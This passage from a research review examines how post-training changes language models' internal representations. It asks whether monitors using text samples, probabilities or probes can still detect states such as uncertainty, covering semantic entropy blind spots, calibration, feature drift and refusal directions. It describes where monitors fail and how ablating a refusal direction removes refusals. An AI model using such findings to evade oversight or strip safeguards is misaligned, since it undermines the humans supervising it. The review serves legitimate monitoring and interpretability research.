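The label "can't" may be too strong, though. To pass the recognition test, a model has to choose the option that training taught it to avoid, from the same pair of options. A model with a strong tendency to choose the trained option would fail even if it still represented the match correctly. The 11% score suggests such a tendency, since guessing would have scored about 25%.

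A model can also follow an instruction without passing the recognition test. Llama began with higher steerability than recognition, so on at least 12% of questions it followed both poles but failed to recognise them. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 719 political survey questions, using the majority views of very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans as the poles, SFT lowered steerability from 46% to 31% but raised recognition from 13% to 33%.

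### Repair by training on recognition

Dierking and colleagues then trained the final Llama models only on recognition tasks, for both poles. After a few updates, recognition and steerability both rose above 90% on unseen questions, and they ended at 94% and 95%. The models still chose the trained pole by default on 90% of questions, although this dropped to 35% in one of the twelve runs. Free-answer scores also recovered, reaching 6.63 for either requested pole, but in some runs many of these answers were malformed.

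Such a quick recovery suggests that SFT had not erased the knowledge. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) describes earlier work on "spurious forgetting", in which brief training on a few old examples restores a skill that had seemed lost. We therefore can't tell from a low score at one point in training whether the knowledge is gone or only hidden.

But the repair also trained the models on something close to the steering task itself, because half of its tasks rewarded the option that SFT had suppressed whenever that option matched a stated principle. Dierking and colleagues acknowledge that the similar wording may explain part of the gain. Steerability on the political questions rose to 66%, well above the 46% the model started with, so restored knowledge cannot be the whole explanation. The experiment shows that a developer can bring back sensitivity to context without giving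 up the trained default, but it leaves open whether lost recognition caused the lost steerability, and the researchers do not claim that it did.

### Unused or not expressed

In this format, a monitor that sees only the chosen option could tell which pole the prompt requested on at least 88% of questions with the original Llama, but on only about 1% with the final models. On the remaining questions, the final models chose the same option under both instructions.

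The instruction may no longer affect the computation behind the choice, or its effect may be too weak to change the outcome. The steerability score is the same in both cases because it records only which option is more probable. If an instruction lowered the probability of the trained option from 99% to 70%, the score would be the same as if the instruction had done nothing, but a monitor with access to the probabilities would detect the drop.

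Dierking and colleagues measured behaviour but not activations, so their results cannot settle the matter. The free answers rule out the simplest version of "no longer used", because the same models still responded to the instruction when they wrote prose. A monitor that relies on a multiple-choice test can therefore greatly overestimate how much information the model's text has lost.

Experiments on a simpler system show that fine-tuning can change what a model produces while leaving its internal representations largely intact. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small models on an artificial grammar in which each symbol had, for example, six interchangeable expansions. They then fine-tuned the models on text that used only three of the six. The models soon stopped producing the other three. Yet when those three appeared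 in the context, the activations were still almost the same as for the equivalent expansions used in fine-tuning, and the models still predicted the next token nearly as well as possible. This ability declined only after orders of magnitude more training.

Their test avoids the weakness of the recognition test, because the correct continuation never required a suppressed form. Luo and colleagues found a similar delay in a model they had pretrained on bilingual text and then fine-tuned on one language. We don't yet know whether value perspectives behave the same way, but the result makes "used but not expressed" a plausible reading of the early part of Llama's decline.

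Identical answers can also come from different internal changes. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) trained models to ignore a user's suggested answer, either by matching outputs or by matching activations. They found that the two methods reduced sycophancy about equally but through different mechanisms.

### Ordinary post-training

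Released models show a much milder loss. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) compared Gemma, Qwen and Llama base models with their instruction-tuned versions on tasks where the context has to override the model's expectations, such as predicting a person's survey answers from their earlier ones. The tuned model was significantly less accurate in 35 of 76 comparisons and more accurate in 7. On general capability tasks, where examples in the prompt only help the model use what it already knows, tuning lowered accuracy in 2 of 24 comparisons.

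Accuracy often fell only slightly. On individual answers to the World Values Survey, it dropped from 42.1% to 40.4% for Gemma and from 41.6% to 39.4% for Llama. The probabilities worsened more. Gemma's average loss on the same task, which is higher when the model gives less probability to the person's actual answer, rose from 1.50 to 4.10. A monitor that uses these probabilities to estimate what the model has inferred about a person would produce badly wrong estimates.

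The closest evidence on whether ordinary tuned models represent a context without expressing it comes from personal advice. Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, had a language model classify replies to 1,652 situations as, for instance, reassuring, challenging or practical. The share of reassuring replies from Olmo 3 rose from 26.9% in the base model to 70.2% after SFT and 74.0% in the final Instruct model. The base model's replies were more varied, but at every stage, agreement with the approach a human adviser had taken in the same situation was barely above chance.

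Kumar and colleagues then trained a probe on Instruct's activations at the end of the prompt. Averaged over three kinds of approach, the probe's prediction matched the approach in the human reply 65.4% of the time, while the model's own replies matched it 30.8% of the time. The gap was widest when the situation called for a constructive challenge, which the probe identified in 75% of cases and the model's replies offered in 5%.

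The model seems to represent this context without expressing it, with two reservations. A probe on the input embeddings, the numbers that stand for the words before the first layer processes them, already reached 59.9%, so most of the probe's success requires little more than the post's vocabulary. Kumar and colleagues also did not probe the base model, so they cannot tell whether post-training widened the gap between what the activations contain and what the replies reveal.

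## Tülu 3 and Gemma 2: what post-training changes in the internal representations

A tuned model's answers can look alike because the activations behind them have become alike, or because different activations now lead to the same words. In 2024, Fierro and colleagues found that instruction-tuned versions of LLaMA represented paraphrases more consistently than the original model did. This finding only concerns inputs with the same meaning. A model that gives two wordings of a question nearly the same activations may still give very different activations to a question it can answer and one it can't.

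### The effective rank of activations

Effective rank condenses the variety of a model's activations into one number. Researchers run the model on thousands of texts, record the last-layer activations at the final token of each, and find the directions along which they vary. The variance along each direction is the square of a singular value of the centred table of activations, divided by the number of texts. Dividing each variance by the total gives shares p that add up to 1, and the measure, known as RankMe, is

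RankMe = exp(−Σ p log p).

The effective rank is 100 when variance is spread equally over 100 directions, and close to 1 when almost all of it is in one direction. The Vendi score uses the same formula to compare several answers to one prompt, while RankMe compares activations across many different texts.

Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, tracked effective rank through the post-training of Tülu 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model that the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama 3.1. Effective rank rose steadily during SFT and DPO and fell steadily during RLVR. They suggest that it rose during DPO because the DPO loss has the same form as the contrastive losses used for image models, which also raise effective rank as the network learns to separate good examples from bad ones.

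The fall during RLVR coincided with a narrower search for solutions. Li, Agrawal and colleagues measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts solves a problem, on questions from a 2023 mathematics competition. After 2,400 steps of RLVR, the model did better than its post-DPO predecessor with 16 attempts but worse with 256. RLVR apparently made the model produce common solutions more reliably but lose some rare ones.

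The rise during SFT fits less well with the idea that tuning makes activations alike. SFT removed more of Olmo 3 Think's output variety than any other stage. If the same is true of Tülu, which went through the same three stages, its answers became more uniform while its activations spread over more directions. A loss of output variety is therefore poor evidence of a collapse inside the model. But the Tülu result comes from a single training recipe, and Li, Agrawal and colleagues describe the links they found between geometry and behaviour as mainly correlational.

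### Why the weights hardly seem to change

Weight matrices also have singular values. A matrix can be split into routes, each of which takes the part of the input along one direction, multiplies it by a strength (the singular value) and outputs the result along one direction. In *GRRR*, Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026) compared these strengths before and after 29 post-training steps, in models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The average cosine between the old and new lists of singular values was above 0.9999 every time.

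In Olmo 3 Think, one of the models, SFT changed the weights by about 25% of their overall size, yet the cosine was still 0.99998. DPO and reinforcement learning together then changed the weights by only 0.2%. The cosine mostly reflects the largest singular values, so it can miss changes in the small ones, but a stricter measure also showed little movement. In the average matrix, the singular value that moved furthest during SFT moved by 5% of the largest one.

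Activations can change a lot even if no singular value does, because they also depend on the input direction of each route. Suppose a layer has two routes with strengths 10 and 1, and its inputs have a standard deviation of 1 along the strong route's input direction and 10 along the weak route's. Both outputs then have a standard deviation of 10, and the effective rank is 2. If training swaps the two input directions, the singular values are still 10 and 1, but the outputs have standard deviations of 100 and 1, and the effective rank drops to about 1.001.

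Qi and colleagues tested whether such redirection matters for performance. They split each update into a part that changes the strengths of existing routes and a part that redirects routes or adds new ones, then removed the first part. In 24 of the 25 steps that had raised mathematics scores, the model stayed within 4.3 points of its score with the full update. Olmo 3 Think after SFT scored 62.0 without the change in strengths and 61.1 with it. The exception, a small Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, lost 20.3 points.

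Most of these removals are less informative than they look, because the removed part was tiny and removing a random part of the same size also made no clear difference. The best evidence comes from a Qwen3 model in which the change in strengths was a substantial part of the update. Removing that change lowered the score by 4.3 points, compared with 15.2 points for a random part of the same size.

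Stable singular values also don't mean that post-training changed the model only superficially. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, added random noise of the same size as a real post-training update. The effective rank of the weights hardly changed, but accuracy on grade-school maths fell from 60% to 5%. A measure that barely changes when a model is this badly damaged can't show that the model's internal states are intact.

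Altaf also found that the released SFT checkpoint of OLMo 2 1B was not trained from the main released version of the base model. The cosine between their weights is 0.00, so they did not start from the same random initialisation. Anyone who compared the two would mistake the difference between two separate training runs for the effect of post-training.

### Crosscoders: one dictionary for two models

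Effective rank counts directions but doesn't show what they represent. To find out, researchers use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild activations by adding up a few directions from a large dictionary. The directions in the dictionary are called features, and many respond to something recognisable, such as Python code. In 2024, Lindsey and colleagues introduced the crosscoder, which learns one dictionary for two models at once.

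The researcher runs the same text through the base model and the chat model (the post-trained version). At each token, the crosscoder turns the pair of activations into a single list of feature strengths f, almost all of them zero. It then rebuilds each model's activations separately, apart from a constant:

base activations ≈ Σ f × d(base)

chat activations ≈ Σ f × d(chat).

Each feature has one strength but two directions, d(base) and d(chat). If d(base) is close to zero, the feature seems to exist only in the chat model.

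*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. The standard crosscoder found 3,176 "chat-only" features, but most of them also exist in the base model.

The problem came from the penalty that keeps the number of active features low. For each feature, this penalty is its strength times the combined length of its two directions. When a feature contributes only a little to the base model, shrinking d(base) to zero can reduce the penalty by more than it increases the error. Training can also split a shared feature into two, one for each model, because two features that always fire together get exactly the same penalty as the shared one. Minder and colleagues found such pairs, with identical directions.

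They replaced the penalty with a limit of about 100 active features per token on average. Under this limit, a split feature takes up two places instead of one. To check the result, they measured how strongly each supposedly chat-only feature was present in the base activations relative to the chat activations. Most of these features in the new crosscoder passed the test.

Some of these features respond when a user states something false, asks about the model's own experiences or requests harmful instructions. Post-training seems to have made the internal difference larger, at least for these distinctions. The features also affect behaviour. Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 features that looked most specific to the chat model and split them into a more specific half and a less specific half. They added each half separately to the base model's activations and ran the rest of the chat model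 on the result. Near the start of an answer, the more specific half closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's own predictions, while the other half closed only 6%.

About 40% of the chat-only features fire mainly on the chat template's markup. Copying the chat model's activations at those positions alone worked as well as or slightly better than adding the most specific features. This fits Peeperkorn and colleagues' earlier finding that tuned models write more varied stories without the template.

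### Feature drift

A crosscoder cannot distinguish a feature that post-training created from an old one that has started to fire in new contexts. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) argue that most of the change comes from old features firing in new contexts, which they call feature drift. They trained sparse autoencoders on the base versions of six Gemma, Llama and Qwen models and applied them to the chat versions. The share of variance the autoencoders failed to explain rose by about 5% when the text changed from web pages to chats, and by only another 2 to 3% when the model changed from base to chat.

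This could simply mean that the two models have nearly the same activations. Galichin and colleagues therefore looked only at tokens where the cosine similarity between the activations was below 0.9. The base dictionary still captured much of what was different about the chat model, but with different features than it used for the base model. Of all the features active in either model, only 10 to 50% were active in both.

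To study refusal in Gemma 2 2B, Galichin and colleagues chose the 64 base-dictionary features that best separated harmful from harmless requests in the chat model, and the 64 that did so best in the base model. Only five features were in both sets. From each set they built an approximation of the direction that controls refusal. When they removed the approximation built from the chat model's set, the share of safe responses to harmful requests fell from about 100% to 10%. When they removed the one built from the base model's set, it fell only to about 70%.

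The chat model evidently uses old features for a new purpose, but they may not be the whole explanation. The approximation had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the true refusal direction and left 74% of its squared length unexplained. A dictionary with far more entries than the activations have dimensions can also approximate a direction that is new. Drift is probably the main process, though the evidence doesn't rule out new features.

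Research on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, supports the same conclusion. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) examines attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. In Llama 3.1 8B, the heads that carry a stated opinion already existed in the base model. Post-training more than doubled the average effect of the ten strongest, from 0.051 to 0.116, but left the heads that retrieve the correct answer essentially unchanged.

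Drift makes monitoring harder. If a state activates different features after tuning, a probe trained on the base model may fail on the tuned model even though the activations still encode the state. Comparing checkpoints fairly requires training a new probe on each one.

### Which layers change most

Earlier work on fine-tuning, which Minder and colleagues review, often found that the upper layers changed most and the lower ones stayed largely intact. Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*. They trained four models on single tasks such as translation, and the activations changed most in roughly the last tenth of the layers.

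It is less clear that full post-training follows this pattern. In the chat models that Galichin and colleagues studied, the share of clearly different tokens was 13.0% about a third of the way through the network, 17.1% just past the middle and 12.7% at three quarters. They found no rise towards the end, but they did not measure the last quarter.

Post-training changes the final matrix, which converts activations into token scores, more in some models than in others. According to *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026), the matrix's structure is virtually identical in the base and tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B, so Gemma's behaviour must have changed because of earlier computation. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, post-training restructured the matrix substantially.

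A layer that changes a lot is also not necessarily important to the task. Li, Sen and colleagues estimated how much each component contributed to the task by corrupting its input, and found only a weak link between how much a layer contributed and how much it had changed. If tuning does act mainly on the last layers, though, a monitor could read a state from the middle layers before the model turns it into uniform text.

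### From geometry to monitorability

None of these measurements shows whether two particular states have become harder to tell apart. For example, a model might have two equally common states, A and B, and activations with two coordinates. Before tuning, the first coordinate is 1 in state A and −1 in state B, and the second is 1 or −1 at random. The table shows three things tuning might do.

| | First coordinate | Second coordinate | Total variance | Effective rank | AUROC of the best probe |
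|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | ±1, set by the state | ±1, random | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Random variation shrinks | ±1, set by the state | ±0.1, random | 1.01 | 1.06 | 1 |
| State difference disappears | always 0 | ±1, random | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| State is lost, variance grows | ±2, random | ±2, random | 8 | 2 | 0.5 |

Shrinking the random variation and deleting the state difference both roughly halve the total variance and bring the effective rank close to 1. A probe still identifies the state perfectly after the random variation shrinks, but it fails once the state difference is deleted. In the last row, the state is also removed, even though the total variance quadruples and the effective rank stays the same.

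Important information in real models also lies in directions with little variance. Li, Agrawal and colleagues removed the ten highest-variance directions from the activations of the OLMo 2 7B base model, and its accuracy on four-option science questions fell only from 97.0% to 96.6%. When they kept only those ten directions, accuracy fell to 15.5%, which is worse than guessing.

*Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) proves that the variances of a layer's activations can be completely different while the network computes the same function and linear probes work just as well. The activations can be multiplied by any invertible matrix, as long as the next layer undoes the change.

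They then separated geometry from information in an experiment. They trained small transformers on artificial sequences that depended on two hidden variables, then post-trained them to choose tokens, using a reward that depended on only one of the variables. Several tokens were equally correct for each choice, and the base model chose among them according to the unrewarded variable, so its choice gave some information about an internal state that did not affect the reward.

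SFT removed most of this clue from the output. The example answers came from a demonstrator that ignored the unrewarded variable when choosing among correct tokens. After the model was trained on these answers, the part of the variable that matters for predicting the next token was still 98% as decodable as before, but the variable's influence on the model's choices had fallen to 15% of its original level. Reinforcement learning with a strong KL penalty reached the same reward and preserved the variable's full influence. Without the penalty, the model settled on one token for each class of correct answers regardless of what came before, although probes could still decode the variable.

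The KL penalty preserves the odds between equally rewarded answers. So if a model's internal state affects which of two equally rewarded wordings it chooses, training with the penalty will keep that dependence. SFT replaces it with the habits of whoever wrote the examples. Li, Zheng and colleagues note that most current reinforcement learning recipes leave the penalty out, as Olmo 3's does.

Variance was a very poor guide to how much information remained. In some runs the unrewarded variable's share of the variance fell about a thousandfold, while probes kept more than 90% of their original success on the part of the variable that affects the next token. Erasing the information almost completely required 50,000 steps of strong weight decay, which constantly shrinks the weights. Even then, it disappeared only where neither the reward nor next-token prediction depended on it.

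These were four-layer networks choosing single tokens, so the percentages will not apply to a chat model. But Li, Zheng and colleagues found a similar pattern in open language models, where information inferred from the context stayed decodable after post-training even as variance in the late layers became more concentrated. A state such as uncertainty affects which tokens are likely to come next, so if the pattern holds more widely, probes should still find uncertainty in a tuned model whose answers no longer show it.

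## Sure or unsure: when ten samples give the same answer

A model that is unsure of an answer should guess differently from one attempt to the next, so a monitor with access only to the text can detect the uncertainty by asking the same question several times. If post-training makes the guesses agree, the monitor can no longer detect uncertainty this way.

### Semantic entropy

In 2023 Kuhn and colleagues turned this idea into a measure called semantic entropy. The monitor draws, say, ten answers and sorts them into groups with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. In the original method, a small language model compares answers in pairs and puts two of them together if each implies the other. If p is the share of the answers in each group,

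semantic entropy = −Σ p log p.

| How ten answers divide | Calculation | Semantic entropy (nats) | Effective number of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −1 log 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 and 3 | −0.7 log 0.7 − 0.3 log 0.3 | 0.61 | 1.8 |
| 4, 3 and 3 | −0.4 log 0.4 − 2 × 0.3 log 0.3 | 1.09 | 3.0 |
| All different | log 10 | 2.30 | 10 |

The score depends only on how the answers divide into groups, so ten matching answers score 0 whether they are right or wrong. Among questions where all ten answers match, every comparison between a wrong answer and a right one is therefore a tie. AUROC counts a tie as half, so it is exactly 0.5 for these questions.

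Ten samples can also miss an answer that the model sometimes gives. A model that gives a second answer 10% of the time will produce ten matching answers in about 35% of sets of ten (0.9¹⁰). *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) cites a finding by McCabe and colleagues that estimates from group counts tend to be too low.

When the answers match and are wrong, the model may be unsure without showing it, or sure and mistaken. An internal state is hidden only in the first case. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) draws this distinction for TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that many people get wrong because of common misconceptions. Models learn these misconceptions from their training text and state them confidently. Average semantic entropy was 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for right ones, a difference too small to detect errors reliably (AUROC 0.58).

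### Single groups on TruthfulQA

Liu (2026) argues in *The Alignment Tax* that post-training causes semantic entropy to fail. Liu drew ten answers of up to 40 tokens to each of 790 TruthfulQA questions and measured the single-cluster rate, the share of questions on which all ten answers fall into one group. The rate was 40% under the main grouping rule, which joins answers that share enough pairs of adjacent letters, and 79% when answers were grouped by embeddings. On 322 questions, the answers varied enough in wording to form several groups under the first rule, but their embeddings were close enough to form only one.

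Liu compared semantic entropy with token entropy, which needs only one answer and its token probabilities. Token entropy is the entropy of the next-token probabilities, averaged over all positions in the answer. A position with two equally likely tokens has an entropy of 0.69 nats, and one with a 99/1 split has 0.06. On the 40% of questions where all ten samples formed a single group, token entropy detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.603, compared with 0.500 for semantic entropy.

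On the first 200 questions, the single-cluster rate was 1.0% for the base version of Qwen3-14B and 28.5% for the tuned version. The average number of clusters fell from 9.26 to 3.58. Liu also followed two smaller models through their training stages. Zephyr is a tuned version of Mistral 7B whose training ends with DPO. Tülu 3 goes through the same stages as Tülu 3.1, so its final model has had both DPO and RLVR.

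| | Base | After SFT | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr: single-cluster rate | 0.0% | 1.5% | 4.0% |
| Zephyr: average number of groups | 9.28 | 8.63 | 8.01 |
| Zephyr: token entropy (nats) | 1.175 | 1.055 | 0.776 |
| Tülu 3: single-cluster rate | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| Tülu 3: average number of groups | 9.46 | 9.02 | 9.31 |

Two other tuned models, Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral's own 7B assistant, had rates of 5.5% and 1.0%. The large effect therefore comes from Qwen alone. Qwen's developers have not released a checkpoint from after SFT but before preference training.

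### What these numbers support

Liu attributes the collapse to DPO rather than SFT. In Zephyr, this conclusion depends on the difference between 1.5% and 4.0%, or three questions and eight. The average number of groups fell by about the same amount during SFT as during DPO. In Tülu 3, the number of groups rose again after SFT.

Liu also concludes that DPO collapses the variety of answers but leaves most of the token entropy. Zephyr kept 66% of the base model's token entropy but 87% of its semantic entropy (1.897 of 2.170 nats). The comparison isn't quite fair, because semantic entropy can't exceed 2.30 nats with ten samples and the base model was close to that limit. Still, these figures don't show that token entropy was better preserved.

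The contrast between 0.500 for semantic entropy and 0.603 for token entropy is also less striking than it looks. The 0.500 follows by construction, and 0.603 means that a wrong answer gets a higher score than a correct one about 60% of the time. Token entropy was just as weak on the questions with several groups (0.587, against 0.572 for semantic entropy). On 200 of the questions, token entropy and answer length together did not predict errors significantly better than length alone. Some of the weakness may come from the labels, because a 3-billion-parameter model judged which answers were correct, and it agreed with the reference answers only 77% of the time.

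The single-cluster rate depends heavily on the grouping rule. On the 200 questions where letter pairs gave 28.5% for Qwen, the original method of mutual implication gave between 6% and 9%. For Mistral's assistant, letter pairs gave 1.0% on 200 questions, while two embedding models gave 78% and 92% on the first 50. The numbers of groups the two embedding models found per question were almost uncorrelated (0.03). Liu takes the two high rates as evidence that the finding is robust, but with so little correlation between the models, it is unclear what either one is measuring.

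The rate also depends on the length of the answers. On 50 questions, Qwen's rate fell from 32% to 8% when Liu raised the limit from 40 to 200 tokens. Part of the drop occurs because longer answers have a smaller share of their letter pairs in common.

The results for mutual implication also count against Liu's explanation. Under that rule, more than 90% of the questions had several groups of answers, yet the AUROC was still only 0.50 to 0.51, so identical answers can't be the main reason for the failure. The groups may have reflected wording more than substance, or Qwen may have been sure of its misconceptions. When Liu allowed Mistral's assistant 200 tokens, semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.625 to 0.639 on the same 200 questions.

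The most important gap is that Liu compared the base and tuned models only by how much their answers varied, not by how well that variation revealed errors. The base version of Qwen gave more than nine different answers in ten samples on average, so its semantic entropy was close to the maximum on most questions. A score that is high on every question is no better at separating sure from unsure than one that is always zero. The experiment shows that Qwen's answers varied much less after tuning, but not that the base model was easier to monitor.

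### Larger and newer models

Liu worked alone as an independent researcher, with models compressed to 4 bits per weight, so results from other teams matter. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 70B on seven sets of tasks. Among the questions the models got wrong, the share whose sampled answers all fell into a single group ranged from 39% on ambiguous trivia to 99% on summaries of financial texts. For GPT-5.4, standard semantic entropy scored between 0.48 and 0.62 across the seven tasks.

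The blind spot therefore exists in much stronger models, but Pawar and colleagues tested no base models, so they can't show that post-training created it. Some of it comes from grouping the answers by embedding, because a summary with one wrong figure has almost the same embedding as a correct one. When they replaced the groups with a graded measure of similarity, the AUROC for GPT-5.4 rose from 0.49 to 0.75 on the summaries and from 0.50 to 0.77 on reading handwritten cheques. The sampled answers evidently differed in informative ways that the grouping had discarded. But for GPT-4.1-mini, the graded measure was no better than guessing on the summaries.

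A score built from token probabilities did better on most tasks, with an AUROC of 0.56 to 0.81 for GPT-5.4. But depending on the task, 21 to 56% of the wrong answers whose samples all fell into a single group had a lower token score, which indicates more confidence, than the typical right answer. In these cases the model was consistent and confident but wrong.

Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, tried to make such errors detectable through further training. They had found that Llama 3 8B gave ten identical outputs for about 12% of its wrong answers on a reading test. They fine-tuned three assistant models on several wordings of each correct answer, and in some versions added DPO that favoured varied sets of answers over repetitive ones.

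On trivia questions, the AUROC of semantic entropy for Qwen2.5-7B rose from 0.732 to 0.839 with both steps. Ordinary SFT with one wording per answer raised it to 0.803, so most of the gain didn't require varied examples. The model's accuracy fell from 58.8% to 52.8%. DPO alone raised the AUROC to 0.807 and left accuracy unchanged.

All the example answers to a question had the same meaning, so they did not teach the models to give conflicting answers. Yet the models' wrong answers became more varied than their right ones. This suggests that the tuned models still had some trace of their uncertainty, which the earlier training had kept out of the samples.

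### Logits and hidden states

In *Semantic Energy*, Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025) looked for this trace in the logits, the raw scores that a model converts into token probabilities. The conversion keeps only the differences between scores, so logits of 10 and 5 give two tokens the same probabilities as logits of 5 and 0. But the higher scores may mean that the model has seen more training text of that kind. They therefore average the logits of the tokens in the answers and treat low values as a sign of uncertainty.

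On questions with a single group, this score reached an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.67 in two models, Qwen3-8B and Baidu's ERNIE. The average gain over semantic entropy was 13 percentage points. (Liu gives about 0.565 for this method, apparently by reading the gain as 13%.) Across all questions, semantic entropy scored 0.70 to 0.77, and the logits scored 0.75 to 0.81. So sampling still detects many of a tuned model's errors on ordinary trivia, and TruthfulQA is an unusually hard case.

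On TruthfulQA, *The Confidence Manifold* reports AUROCs between 0.77 and 0.92 for probes of hidden states, compared with 0.58 for semantic entropy. Liu cites HALT, another method that reads the middle layers, which scores 0.877 on Qwen2.5-7B. The activations contain more information about errors than ten sampled answers do.

But these probes are trained on answers labelled right or wrong, so they may not detect uncertainty. A probe could instead learn which topics people often have misconceptions about, much as Laubrock's probes picked up surface cues in the prompt. To show that post-training hides uncertainty, researchers would have to train uncertainty probes on the base and tuned versions of the same model, then compare each probe's results with the uncertainty visible in that version's sampled text.

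### Calibration after post-training

Calibration is one property that several groups have measured both before and after tuning. A model is calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when its confidence is 70%, and likewise at every other level. The usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts predictions into bands of similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

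ECE = Σ (share of predictions in the band) × |accuracy − average confidence|.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares the base and tuned versions of six Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on MMLU, a test with four options per question. It measures each model's confidence either by the probability of the answer letter or by a percentage the model states when asked about one option at a time.

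| Range of ECE over six models | Base | Tuned, without chat template | Tuned, with chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer letter | 0.04–0.10 | 0.08–0.38 | 0.11–0.42 |
| Stated percentage | 0.17–0.52 | 0.21–0.71 | 0.41–0.71 |

Tuning made every model more accurate but worse calibrated, and the chat template added a little more calibration error. For stated percentages, the worst of the six models had an error of 0.71. Since one option in four is correct, a model that said it was 96% confident in every option, right or wrong, would get the same score. A monitor would learn nothing from the stated confidence of a model that answered that way.

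Confidence can still be informative when ECE is high. If a model states 99% confidence for answers it reliably gets right and 95% for guesses, a monitor that has learned this pattern can tell them apart.

Part of the overconfidence depends on who seems to have given the answer. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues moved the same answer from the assistant's turn to the user's, average confidence fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on how they asked for the confidence, and calibration improved. A monitor can use this method without retraining the model.

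Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) provide the closest independent check on Liu in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They drew 50 answers per question, grouped them by meaning and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. In more than 650 experiments on trivia and mathematics, base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, while many tuned models were overconfident. They also compared a base Mistral 7B with SFT and DPO versions closely related to the ones Liu used. The DPO version was badly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. This supports Liu's suspicion of DPO more strongly than the three and eight questions do.

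Their explanation starts from what each kind of training rewards. On some type of question, a model might be able to narrow the answer down to A, which is right 60% of the time, or B, which is right 40% of the time. Prediction training gives the lowest loss if the model answers A 60% of the time and B 40%, for a semantic entropy of 0.67 nats. Training that rewards correct answers gives the highest average reward if the model always answers A, which reduces the entropy to 0. The model has no more information about the right answer than before, but its samples no longer reflect its uncertainty.

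SFT also trains the model to predict text, so on this account it should preserve calibration, at least on questions like those in its data. But *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) found that SFT alone made models overconfident on MMLU. This finding is consistent with the account if the SFT data was very different from MMLU. Label smoothing, which stops training from pushing the probability of the example token to 1, reduced the overconfidence.

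The cause inside the network is still unclear. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found that entropy neurons, which earlier work had linked to how confident a model's predictions are, were almost the same before and after post-training.

The monitor may be able to detect some of the hidden doubt by rephrasing the question. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 and found that the chat model's answers depended more on how the question was worded. Ten matching answers to the same wording are therefore weaker evidence of confidence than matching answers to ten different wordings.

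### Training a model to state its doubt

Asking a tuned model whether its answer is true is often unreliable. When Liu did this, the model said yes to about 90% of its own answers on TruthfulQA, and the AUROC was 0.427, worse than guessing. On grade-school maths the AUROC was 0.608. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) traces part of the problem to benchmarks that give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a guess with a 20% chance of being right scores 0.2 points more on average than admitting uncertainty. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to describe themselves consistently, cites evidence that reinforcement learning can make calibration even worse.

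This results from the reward, which developers can change. Suppose the model must state a confidence c and loses (c − 1)² points if its answer is right and c² if it is wrong. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, the model loses 0.24 points on average by stating 60% and 0.40 by stating 100%. It now does best by reporting its uncertainty honestly, and a monitor could read that uncertainty from the text.

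Stated confidence can lose its variety too. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models to state their confidence both before and after they reason. When all the rewards were applied from the start, the estimates made before reasoning collapsed to a handful of values early in training and never recovered. Training those estimates first kept them varied enough to improve. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a related weakness in reinforcement learning, which can only work with the confidence values the model already produces. It therefore adds a round of SFT to adjust the range of stated values before reinforcement learning begins.

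## Refusals: one answer, different judgements of harm

Assistants usually decline requests in one of a few stock phrases. A model may give the same refusal whether it treated the request as harmful or harmless. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user asked Llama 3.2 1B how to "smash" an exam, and the model replied that it couldn't help. A monitor can't tell from that reply whether the model took the question to be about violence.

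### The refusal direction

In *Refusal in language models is mediated by a single direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found a direction in the activations that controls refusal in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. To find it, they averaged the activations at the last token of the prompt over harmful requests, did the same for harmless ones, and subtracted one average from the other. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests, and erasing it stopped them from refusing harmful ones. (It also affects what models report about their own internal states.)

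This method compares harmful requests that the model refuses with harmless ones that it answers. Harm and refusal always change together in such a comparison, so the direction could encode either.

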